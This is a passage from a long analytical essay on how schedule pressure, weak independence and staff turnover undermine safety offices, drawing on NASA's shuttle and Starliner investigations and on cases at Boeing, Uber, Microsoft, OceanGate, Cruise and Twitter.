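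The kind of safety office NASA needed depends on which explanation is right. If senior managers lacked information, an office with good records and direct access to them might have saved Challenger. If people who had the information misjudged it, the office would also have needed engineers who could win an argument with Marshall's engineers about the joint. There is evidence for both explanations, since Moore did not know about the launch constraint, while Mulloy knew about it and kept waiving it.

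### What happened to the reforms

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA created the office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its head never received that authority, and the safety staff at the field centres still depended on the programmes for money.

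In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, but NASA did not introduce it. In 2003 a programme's budget still affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a centre. NASA had never carried out this part of the reform, so the problem was not a result of the reform decaying.

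Other protections did weaken. The shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident. A 1996 contract moved much of the responsibility for safety to a private company, and NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that year and found no unacceptable new risk. In 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. In 2002, a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to every launch.

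NASA had also returned to some arrangements the Rogers Commission had criticised. Kennedy again placed its safety staff under the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. At Johnson, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, that official had to independently assess work that included their own. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had one safety staff member.

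Waivers had become routine at NASA. Of 4,222 items in the most critical categories, 3,233 had a waiver, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA's responses to two debris strikes suggest how much caution it had lost. In December 1988, two months after the shuttle returned to service, debris hit Atlantis during launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. In January 2003, engineers discovered on the second day of Columbia's flight that foam had struck its wing, but managers declined to request pictures. The cases are less alike because Columbia was not carrying a robotic arm, but managers could have asked for images taken from outside the shuttle.

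### The Node 2 deadline

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the date was realistic at first, but that NASA kept it even after problems had used up the spare time in the schedule. By late 2002, NASA had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months to meet it.

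Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date. In monthly briefings for the administrator, the days of margin left before the launch usually filled more than half the slides. To gain time, managers planned work over the winter holidays, reduced some tests and arranged to hire a third shift. NASA was accepting extra risk to meet the 19 February target, although by December 2002 the managers' own chart put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April.

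The deadline affected Columbia's last mission even though the shuttle was not going to the space station. Managers planned to modify Columbia as soon as it landed so it could help with the station flights. Flight controllers were also too busy to renew their certifications on time, and seven of those working on Columbia's mission had let theirs lapse.

The board concluded that NASA's commitment to the date influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch. The evidence that it affected decisions about foam is weaker, and the board said only that the commitment "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes. Charts, emails and interviews show that managers were thinking about the date, but investigators found no record of a manager choosing it over the crew's safety.

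### The safety office and the foam

In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. The foam came from a ramp beside the struts that attached the shuttle to the tank. NASA had always classed known losses from this spot as "in-flight anomalies", but it classed this one as an "action", a less serious category, and set a deadline for resolving it that fell after the next launch. It later moved the deadline to after Columbia's launch. Because the loss was not officially an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and nobody discussed it there.

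At the readiness review for the mission before Columbia's, where NASA decided to keep flying, headquarters safety staff presented an estimate of a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the estimate sleight of hand. It used a sample of 61 flights that left out three known earlier losses, and it treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though only the left had ever done so. The 99 per cent figure probably came from counting one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which gives a loss rate of 0.8 per cent.

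The board itself estimated that foam came off the ramp on about 10 per cent of flights. With ten flights left before the deadline, that rate gave a 65 per cent chance of at least one foam loss, compared with about 10 per cent if the rate were 1 per cent per flight.

The head of safety questioned the case for flying at that review. Those present agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the launch went ahead. The safety office took part in the review and had to sign off before launch, but its questions affected, at most, how NASA described the risk.

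Safety staff had raised a similar doubt in 1992, after debris gouged the front edge of Atlantis's right wing. NASA closed the case, calling the damage "unexplained" but probably caused by debris in orbit. The safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch, but managers approved it. That flight returned safely, so it gave the office no evidence to support its objection.

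During Columbia's final flight, safety staff sat on the team that studied the foam strike, in the room where engineers evaluated problems, and on the Mission Management Team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent". In 1986 safety staff had not been in the meetings at all. NASA had since given them better access, but they depended on the programme for resources and could not do detailed analyses independently. They could therefore only approve the engineers' work or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more.

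The damage estimate badly needed independent analysis, but the safety staff did no extra checking. Engineers made the estimate with a computer model called Crater, which they applied to foam about 400 times larger than anything it was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk, but nobody consulted the experienced engineers in California.

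Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team and was also responsible for preparing the next flight. In an email during the mission, she called the earlier argument for flying with the foam problem "lousy", although she had not challenged it at the review. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, most of her questions about the strike were about how it might affect the next launch rather than what to do for Columbia.

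### Starliner

Boeing designed and owns Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the space station, and NASA buys flights on it. In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew on its first test with a crew. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Controllers recovered four thrusters and the capsule docked. NASA brought it back without a crew in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

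An independent team investigated for NASA and drew on 66 interviews for its account of how the organisation behaved. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the team's 312-page report, which NASA released with some passages blacked out on 19 February 2026. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, a category that includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia but also covers any accident that causes more than $2 million of damage.

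NASA held the Node 2 date fixed, but Starliner's launch date kept slipping by small amounts, which created a different kind of pressure. During the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Isaacman spoke of "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts. A team that always expects to launch within a few months has little reason to begin a test that takes a year. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) describes a similar finding by the investigators, that being constantly close to launch limited work to reduce risk and wore people out.

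NASA's inspector general also blamed overconfidence, concluding in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that NASA had accepted unrealistic schedules from Boeing because of the company's long experience in space. NASA did not use its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator.

The thrusters' history resembles that of the O-rings and the foam, and fits the normalisation of deviance. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first, in 2019, had suggested that they might overheat. Isaacman said that investigations of those flights often stopped before finding the cause, or accepted a problem as unexplained. NASA then agreed to fly a crew without resolving the overheating.

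NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Witnesses routinely told investigators that managers in the commercial crew programme, which was responsible for both companies' capsules, could succeed only if Starliner launched. Those managers would have a reason to resist bad news even with a generous schedule.

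While the astronauts were at the station, NASA and Boeing argued about whether they should return in Starliner. Some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Investigators had criticised the same reversal after both shuttle accidents. One interviewee compared opposing the managers to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. According to SpaceQ, NASA teams outside the commercial crew programme felt excluded from critical decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outsiders' input.

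NASA's safety office would have had more responsibility for the investigation if the agency had declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after the docking, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that without a declaration it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. NASA OIG found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight, partly because of ambiguous rules. As with the foam in 2002, how managers classified the problem helped determine who would examine it.

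Unlike in the Challenger and Columbia cases, NASA chose the cautious option with Starliner. The investigators also found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout the mission. It is unclear how much the safety staff contributed to the decision, and the circumstances made caution easier. The Thiokol engineers had one evening to make their case and Columbia's flight lasted 16 days, whereas the Starliner teams had almost three months, a crew safe on the station and another company's capsule to bring them home. The caution was reasonable. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, and if a crew had been aboard, losing the one remaining backup too would have killed them.

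The criticism of NASA's leaders calls for some caution. Isaacman was judging decisions made under an earlier administrator, Bill Nelson, so he had less to lose by being harsh. The interviewees also already knew how the flight had turned out. But the outside team had reached its findings by November 2025, and NASA's inspector general separately criticised the schedules.

Isaacman said that NASA would not repeat the mistake of setting "endless target launch dates", and would fly no more crews on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the faults. Before the report came out, managers had hoped to launch the next test, without a crew, in April 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that in June the agency and Boeing were still working through the problems, and that the flight could be as much as a year away.

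## Do investigations of commercial technology firms find the same thing?

Unlike NASA, commercial firms face pressure from rivals, shareholders and customers who can buy elsewhere. Investigators have examined five of these firms in detail after accidents or a security failure: the aircraft maker Boeing, Uber's self-driving car unit, Microsoft, the submersible operator OceanGate and the robotaxi company Cruise. They criticised the leaders or the culture of each. Boeing is the only one where official investigators made schedule pressure a central part of their explanation, and it is hard to separate there from the pressure to save money.

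### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had let Boeing leave it out of their manual.

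The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. They were the closest equivalent to safety staff in the 737 MAX's certification, though some also worked as ordinary technical experts for Boeing. Boeing's vice-president for safety, security and compliance in commercial aircraft also ran their unit.

The representatives knew a good deal about the danger, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told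 the FAA. Representatives also raised concerns about two problems that later occurred in the crashes. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly.

These warnings went to colleagues at Boeing, who did not act on them adequately. The committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. NASA's Marshall center had similarly kept its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters to itself. Some of the representatives' failures to report concerns broke no FAA rules, so following the rules more strictly would not have been enough.

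A Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, suggests why a representative might have kept quiet. More than 520 members of the certification unit took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had experienced it more than once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to the committee that 97 per cent understood the process for reporting undue pressure, but knowing the process would have been little help to the 29 per cent who worried about what would happen to them if they used it.

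In their comments, respondents mentioned schedule pressure, heavy workloads and the confusion of having two roles. The survey supports the idea that deadlines affected the representatives, but it can't show how much of the pressure came from deadlines.

### Was it the schedule or the cost?

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a competing aircraft, the A320neo. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the day the MAX was first powered up and later to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" and said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

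The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that cost, schedule and production pressures had undermined the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX. Some of its best examples concern cost more than time. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for an extra check on airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because the check might have required pilots to train in a simulator, which the programme had been told to avoid.

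Boeing employees had the same motive in June 2013, when they planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Less certification work would have saved time as well as money, but Boeing would still have wanted to avoid extra training even if it had given the programme another year. A safety office in that position has to resist pressure from commercial promises about the product as well as from deadlines.

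The most direct complaint about the schedule came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, who was not on the safety staff. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He was worried about exhausted workers and falling quality, and said the military would pause production in such a situation. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson wrote to Muilenburg after the first crash, and then to every member of the board of directors less than three weeks before the second crash.

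But the committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. His experience does show how Boeing treated a warning about its schedule.

A worried representative could not depend on the FAA for support. Several FAA officials told the committee that the agency's managers had overruled its own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

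The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be careful with the report's harsher judgements of motive, but the survey, the emails and the evidence of testing cuts come from Boeing's own documents.

### Boeing's new reporting lines

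In 2021, after the crashes, Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief executive through the chief engineer. The certification unit, which has more than 1,000 members, is now part of the safety officer's organisation, separate from the design engineers and the business units. On an organisation chart, the unit looks much more independent than Marshall's quality office did in 1986.

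Congress ordered an outside review of how well this worked. The panel included people from airlines, unions, universities, NASA and the FAA itself, and held more than 250 interviews. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with certification staff, but that managers could still punish them through their pay or their place on the furlough list. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. Although their supervisors had changed "on paper", some engineers had little or no contact with the new ones and still answered to the old ones.

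The panel found similar problems with safety reports. A manager who decided employees' pay and promotions might also have to investigate a report from within the same chain of command. Many employees did not trust Speak Up, the company's reporting system, to keep them anonymous, and preferred to take concerns to their own manager. This may work well with a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way.

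Boeing had also lost experienced people, many of whom left or retired during the pandemic. The certification unit had enough members, but its level of experience was declining. Its most expert members had less time to train others because they had to do more of the certification work. The panel warned that Boeing would need more of these staff to maintain or raise its production rate.

Product safety made up about 4 per cent of the company's annual incentive award for 2022. It had its own targets, but the award gave managers little reason to prioritise safety.

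The law did not ask the panel to investigate particular accidents, so its report is better evidence about independence than about deadlines. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel published its findings, a door plug blew out of a 737-9 that had just taken off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of the aircraft's body that fills the space for an exit an airline doesn't need. Eight people had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

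*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what happened at Boeing's Renton factory. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff asked a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to repair five damaged rivets beside the door plug. Spirit's workers painted over the rivets, and Boeing rejected the work. Meanwhile, the aircraft continued along the production line, where workers fitted seats and panels everywhere except next to the plug.

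By 17 September the problem had reached senior managers. Someone wrote in the factory's log that day that if anyone needed to remove something, "a removal needs to [be] written first". This meant creating a removal record, which would list the steps for putting the parts back and require a quality inspector to approve the result. The next morning someone opened the plug without creating the record, and someone closed it on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. Because there was no record, nothing prompted an inspector to look for the bolts.

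On 20 September a quality inspector gave final approval to the rivet work. The inspector told investigators that this involved checking that others had signed for each step, without looking at the aircraft. Like the head of safety at the invented battery company, the inspector approved a file that left out the most important fact.

Boeing already knew that its removal process was unreliable. The instructions were more than 50 pages long, and the company had revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA recorded 16 compliance problems involving them. In June 2023, three months before someone opened the plug, Boeing began a formal assessment of the risks of removals, but it had not finished the assessment when the accident happened. The safety process had found roughly the right problem but had not changed what workers did in September. The NTSB nevertheless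 concluded that Boeing's safety management system, its company-wide procedure for finding and controlling hazards, had not identified the risk of this kind of failure in advance.

It is unclear whether anyone was hurrying. A door specialist could have stayed late or closed the plug the next day, so doing the job properly would have caused very little delay. Several production workers told investigators about workplace pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none said they had been pushed to do work beyond their abilities. Investigators never discovered who closed the plug, so they could not ask whether that person had been hurrying.

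There is better evidence that rapid growth in production did harm. Output had fallen below ten aircraft a month during the pandemic and then risen to between 30 and 38. To handle the increase, Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The manager of the 737 programme estimated that close to half of employees had more than ten years' experience a decade earlier, compared with 25 or 30 per cent after the accident. The member of the 24-person door team who usually opened the plugs had about 25 years' experience and was on leave on both days. The senior vice-president of quality knew of no assessment of the risks of these staff changes.

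The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it also blamed weak enforcement by the FAA. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reported that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident and that the underlying deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements since the previous summer but the company needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

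### Uber's missing safety office

Boeing's safety staff had little protection, but Uber's self-driving unit had no safety office at all in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if the software failed, was looking at a phone.

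The unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Several months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. A safety office exists to question changes like this, because a person watching a machine that nearly always works will eventually stop paying attention. Uber's managers could have checked for inattention by watching recordings from inside the cars, but they rarely did.

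The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving cars.

*The New York Times* reported shortly after the crash that Uber hoped to offer rides without a human driver by the end of 2018, and that staff were preparing to show the cars to the new chief executive that spring. But the NTSB did not include a deadline in its probable cause or contributing factors. The case is stronger evidence of what can happen without safety staff than of how schedule pressure affects them. A deadline might explain why nobody created a safety office, but so might inexperience or a belief that every engineer was already looking after safety.

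### Microsoft and the key nobody replaced

Microsoft had many security staff, whose work resembles that of safety staff, though the harm they try to prevent comes from an attacker. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They used a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge credentials for other people's accounts.

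The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, reported on the intrusion in 2024. It found that Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. Staff had been replacing such keys by hand, but the company stopped this after the procedure contributed to a major outage of its cloud services. Stopping avoided an outage that customers would notice at once, but it left a less visible security risk, because Microsoft had no automatic replacement system ready and no alarm to tell staff that a key was too old.

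The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It criticized the company for giving too low a priority to security investment and risk management, though it did not point to a particular launch date. It also suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new cloud features until they had made substantial security improvements. This is close to a finding about schedule pressure, because it treats the steady release of features as competing with security for time and attention. The board said less about whether security staff had argued for more and been overruled.

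Microsoft accepted the criticism. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in May 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals. Bill Gates had given employees a similar instruction in 2002. The board cited his memo as a standard Microsoft had drifted from, which is a reason to doubt that such instructions last long without enforcement.

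### OceanGate and the employee who objected

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with an experimental carbon-fibre hull. *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crews and passengers. In January 2018 he described defects in a written report to Rush and called for better testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him within days. Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, the company sued him, and he dropped the complaint as part of a settlement.

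The US Coast Guard's 2025 report on the disaster describes the dismissal as part of a pattern. Investigators found that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. They also found that the company's practices differed widely from its written safety procedures. They judged that the whistleblower agency had handled Lochridge's complaint too slowly and that the government had missed a chance to intervene.

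Lochridge's warning was about *Titan*'s first hull, which OceanGate replaced after it cracked, so he did not exactly predict the implosion. The second hull failed after the company kept diving despite signs of damage in 2022. But by then OceanGate had fired Lochridge, the person most willing to stop a dive, and everyone else had seen it happen.

The company was under some schedule pressure and was short of money. Tony Nissen, a former engineering director, told a Coast Guard hearing in 2024 that he had felt pressed to get the submersible into the water. The Coast Guard put more weight on the design of the hull, the lack of outside certification and Rush's control of the company. Rush made the decisions and also piloted the submersible on its last dive, so he must have underestimated the danger. His confidence was a bigger obstacle for a safety officer than a deadline would have been, because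 more time would not have persuaded him to run the tests Lochridge wanted.

### Cruise as a test case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, after the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of withholding information about the dragging.

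Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what had gone wrong in its dealings with officials. The firm's 2024 report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. In the meetings, Cruise's staff relied on a video of the crash to reveal the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive officials. Senior staff had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

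The report gives little support for blaming haste, although Cruise had been expanding quickly. Knowledge of the danger was widespread within hours, and leaving it out of a conversation saved the company no time. Even when no launch is at stake, information can fail to reach the people who need it because managers see those people as opponents.

The lawyers examined how Cruise responded to the crash, and a technical firm separately examined the car. Neither had to give a full account of how safety staff had influenced earlier decisions to put more taxis on the road. Cruise also chose and paid the law firm, so the lawyers' conclusion that nobody intended to mislead deserves more caution than a similar finding by a government board.

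### How the five firms compare

| Case | Position of safety staff | What people in the firm knew | Main pressure | What investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, MAX crashes | Employees acting for the regulator, on Boeing's payroll | MCAS relied on one sensor and pilots might respond too slowly | Competition with Airbus, cost, pilot training | Cost and schedule pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, weak FAA oversight |
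| Boeing, door plug | Quality inspectors who relied on records | The removal process often failed | Rising production with inexperienced staff | Training, guidance and oversight, weak FAA enforcement |
| Uber | No safety division or safety manager | Test cars needed an attentive human | Plans for a driverless service | A distracted operator, poor safety culture, weak state oversight |
| Microsoft | Many security staff | Old keys needed replacing | New features and uninterrupted service | Low priority for security |
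| OceanGate | A director who objected and lost his job | The hull needed more testing | Money and paying passengers | Design, lack of certification, intimidation of staff |
| Cruise | Not the main subject of the inquiry | The car had dragged a pedestrian | Bad publicity | Leadership and hostility to regulators |

The clearest common feature is that somebody in the firm already had an important piece of the information, as was also true at NASA before both shuttle accidents. The firms differed in how far the information spread. At Boeing it stayed among colleagues or in the wrong records. At OceanGate it reached the chief executive, and an employee lost his job as a result. At Cruise it spread through the company but not outside it. Uber is the weakest example because it had no safety office, so there may have been nobody whose job was to combine the information.

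Outside checks were also weak in several of these cases. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees, Arizona required little of Uber, and OceanGate operated without certification. Cruise is an exception, since California suspended its permits once officials learned what had happened. Microsoft's customers had even less power over its internal security, though one of them, the State Department, detected the intrusion.

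The position of the safety staff differed from firm to firm. Boeing had a unit of more than 1,000 people, Uber had none, and Microsoft's large security workforce did not prevent a basic failure. Having a safety office therefore isn't enough, although Uber's case suggests that a firm without one can more easily fail to ask obvious questions.

Deadlines appear in the findings less often than the stories of these firms might suggest. The House committee explicitly tied schedule pressure to safety. The Cyber Safety Review Board made a related criticism of Microsoft's priorities, and the growth in production helps explain the inexperience of Boeing's workforce in 2023. At OceanGate and Cruise, the leaders' attitudes explain more than deadlines do. The five firms support the broader claim that safety staff lose influence when their advice threatens something the leaders badly want, such as a launch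 date, a cheaper aircraft, an uninterrupted service or the belief that the design is sound.

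## What does unstable leadership add?

The safety staff at Boeing and OceanGate lost influence while they were still in their jobs. A safety office can also lose influence when its staff leave, or when the executives who listened to them leave. After a resignation, someone new must still sign the release form, but that person may not know what to ask.

### What a departing safety leader takes along

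When safety leaders leave, a firm loses some of its knowledge of past incidents. Records tend to contain the conclusions but leave out the doubts. Someone who worked on an old fault may remember that the repair was largely a guess, but a successor may find only a file marked "resolved".

The reasons for rules disappear in a similar way. Suppose the invented battery company makes every pack rest for two days before its heat test, because a cell once passed the test straight after charging and swelled the next day. The head of safety who wrote the rule knows why it exists, but the test manual mentions only the two days. After the head of safety leaves, a product manager who needs to save time asks what the rule is for, and nobody knows. The rule delays every launch and has no visible benefit, so the company drops it.

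Safety staff also learn a lot informally, for instance when an engineer mentions over lunch that a test looked odd. This depends on relationships that end when either person leaves, so a firm loses them at a faster rate than it loses staff. If a third of the safety staff and a third of the engineers leave each year, independently of one another, 44 per cent of the relationships between them survive one year and 20 per cent survive two.

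When a head of safety leaves, the hardest thing to pass on to a successor is credibility with executives. Executives can learn little from ten fruitless delays about whether a safety office is overcautious, so they have to judge its head by other evidence, such as whether that person was right about smaller problems. A new head has no such record. Executive turnover causes the same problem, because a new chief executive never saw the times when the head of safety was right.

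### The weak position of an interim head

While a company looks for a new head of safety, a deputy often fills in. The deputy may have the same right to refuse a launch, but has more to lose by using it. The executives who want the product released will also choose the permanent head. Even a deputy who doesn't want the job may have to go back to working beside the people whose launch they stopped.

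The builders know that the deputy is temporary, so they have a reason to put off expensive safety work until they learn what the next head wants, or to get a doubtful product approved before someone stricter arrives.

This argument rests on incentives rather than a count of refusals. Some interim heads will be freer to refuse than a permanent one. For example, a respected engineer a year from retirement could stop a launch without losing much personally.

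### Twitter in late 2022

Twitter, the social network now called X, lost its heads of security, privacy and compliance within two days. Their work resembled that of safety staff, but they mainly tried to prevent the misuse or exposure of users' private information. In May 2022 the company had settled charges that it targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security. It paid $150 million and accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Under the order, Twitter had to assess the risks of each new or modified product before launching it.

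Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and laid off about half the workforce on 4 November. Most of what is known about the following weeks comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing that draws on sworn testimony from former employees.

Musk wanted to relaunch Twitter Blue, a paid subscription, quickly. Subscribers would get the tick that had previously shown that Twitter had verified the account's owner. Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, testified that Musk insisted on launching "right now", although the remaining teams were struggling to keep the site running. According to Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, the engineers worked so fast that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's process. The security team recommended ways to stop people from buying a tick to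 impersonate someone else, but Twitter did not follow some of them. The new version launched on 9 November. Impersonators soon appeared, including a fake Eli Lilly account that announced that insulin was free, and Twitter suspended the service the next day.

Kissner and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned on 9 November, and Kieran resigned on 10 November, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). So all three were still in their posts when Twitter cut the review short. They had long knowledge of the company and the backing of a federal order, but they could not slow the launch. Their resignations can't explain that failure, though the layoffs five days earlier may have contributed to it.

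The three resignations left nobody on the committee that interpreted Twitter's data policies and kept them in line with the FTC's order. Kissner testified that about half of the controls in the security programme no longer had an owner. A control is a safeguard, such as a limit on who may open a database, and its owner is the employee responsible for making it work. Kieran estimated that about 37 per cent of privacy controls had no owner. These controls were still in the company's documents, but nobody was responsible for noticing if they failed.

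Seth Wilson, who directed the team that handled security threats, asked Musk who should now hear about incidents. Musk replied, "just go straight to me." Incident reports would then go to the person demanding the fast launches. The arrangement did give Wilson a direct line to the chief executive, and investigators have often criticised safety offices for reporting too low in an organisation. Wilson later saw a screenshot of a text message in which Musk ordered that an executive assistant be given access to certain systems and threatened to fire anyone who stood in the way.

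Security staff kept some influence after the departures. In December, Musk directed staff to give an outside journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalist worked through people inside the company instead of getting direct access. These employees had no chief to object for them, but they knew the systems well enough to carry out the instruction more safely. The same month, staff had to move servers between data centres within days or weeks. Company policy required them to wipe the data first, but they didn't have time to arrange a move that complied.

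Turnover also made it harder for outsiders to check the company. Twitter had hired the accounting firm EY to assess its security and privacy programme, as the FTC's order required. EY's main contact at the company changed six times in two months. EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but Twitter said it lacked the staff to help and eventually proposed 15 March. EY also needed a manager who could vouch for how the programme had operated. By February it doubted that Twitter still had one, and it resigned that month.

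The company blamed the FTC and, in July 2023, asked a federal court to end or change the order, arguing that the agency was harassing it and had pressed EY to find fault. An EY partner testified that FTC staff would have been surprised by a report with no negative findings in certain areas, but gave the timetable, lack of staff and changes in management as the reasons for resigning. The judge ruled that he had no power to release the company from FTC oversight, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

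In May 2026 X Corp. cited the turnover when it asked the FTC itself to cancel the order. It argued that everyone responsible for the old failures had left and that new staff had built a "world-class" programme. FTI, a consulting firm that the FTC had approved, found no material breach of the order between May 2023 and May 2025. The digital rights group EFF replied that claims of a fresh start deserved scepticism, and pointed to a large data breach in 2025. In June the FTC (2026) invited public comments on the request.

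Neither account is neutral, since the Justice Department was trying to win a case with testimony from people who had left, and the consultants assessed the programme for the company. But the two accounts mostly describe different periods. The two years FTI assessed began six months after the resignations, so Twitter's protections could have failed in late 2022 and recovered later.

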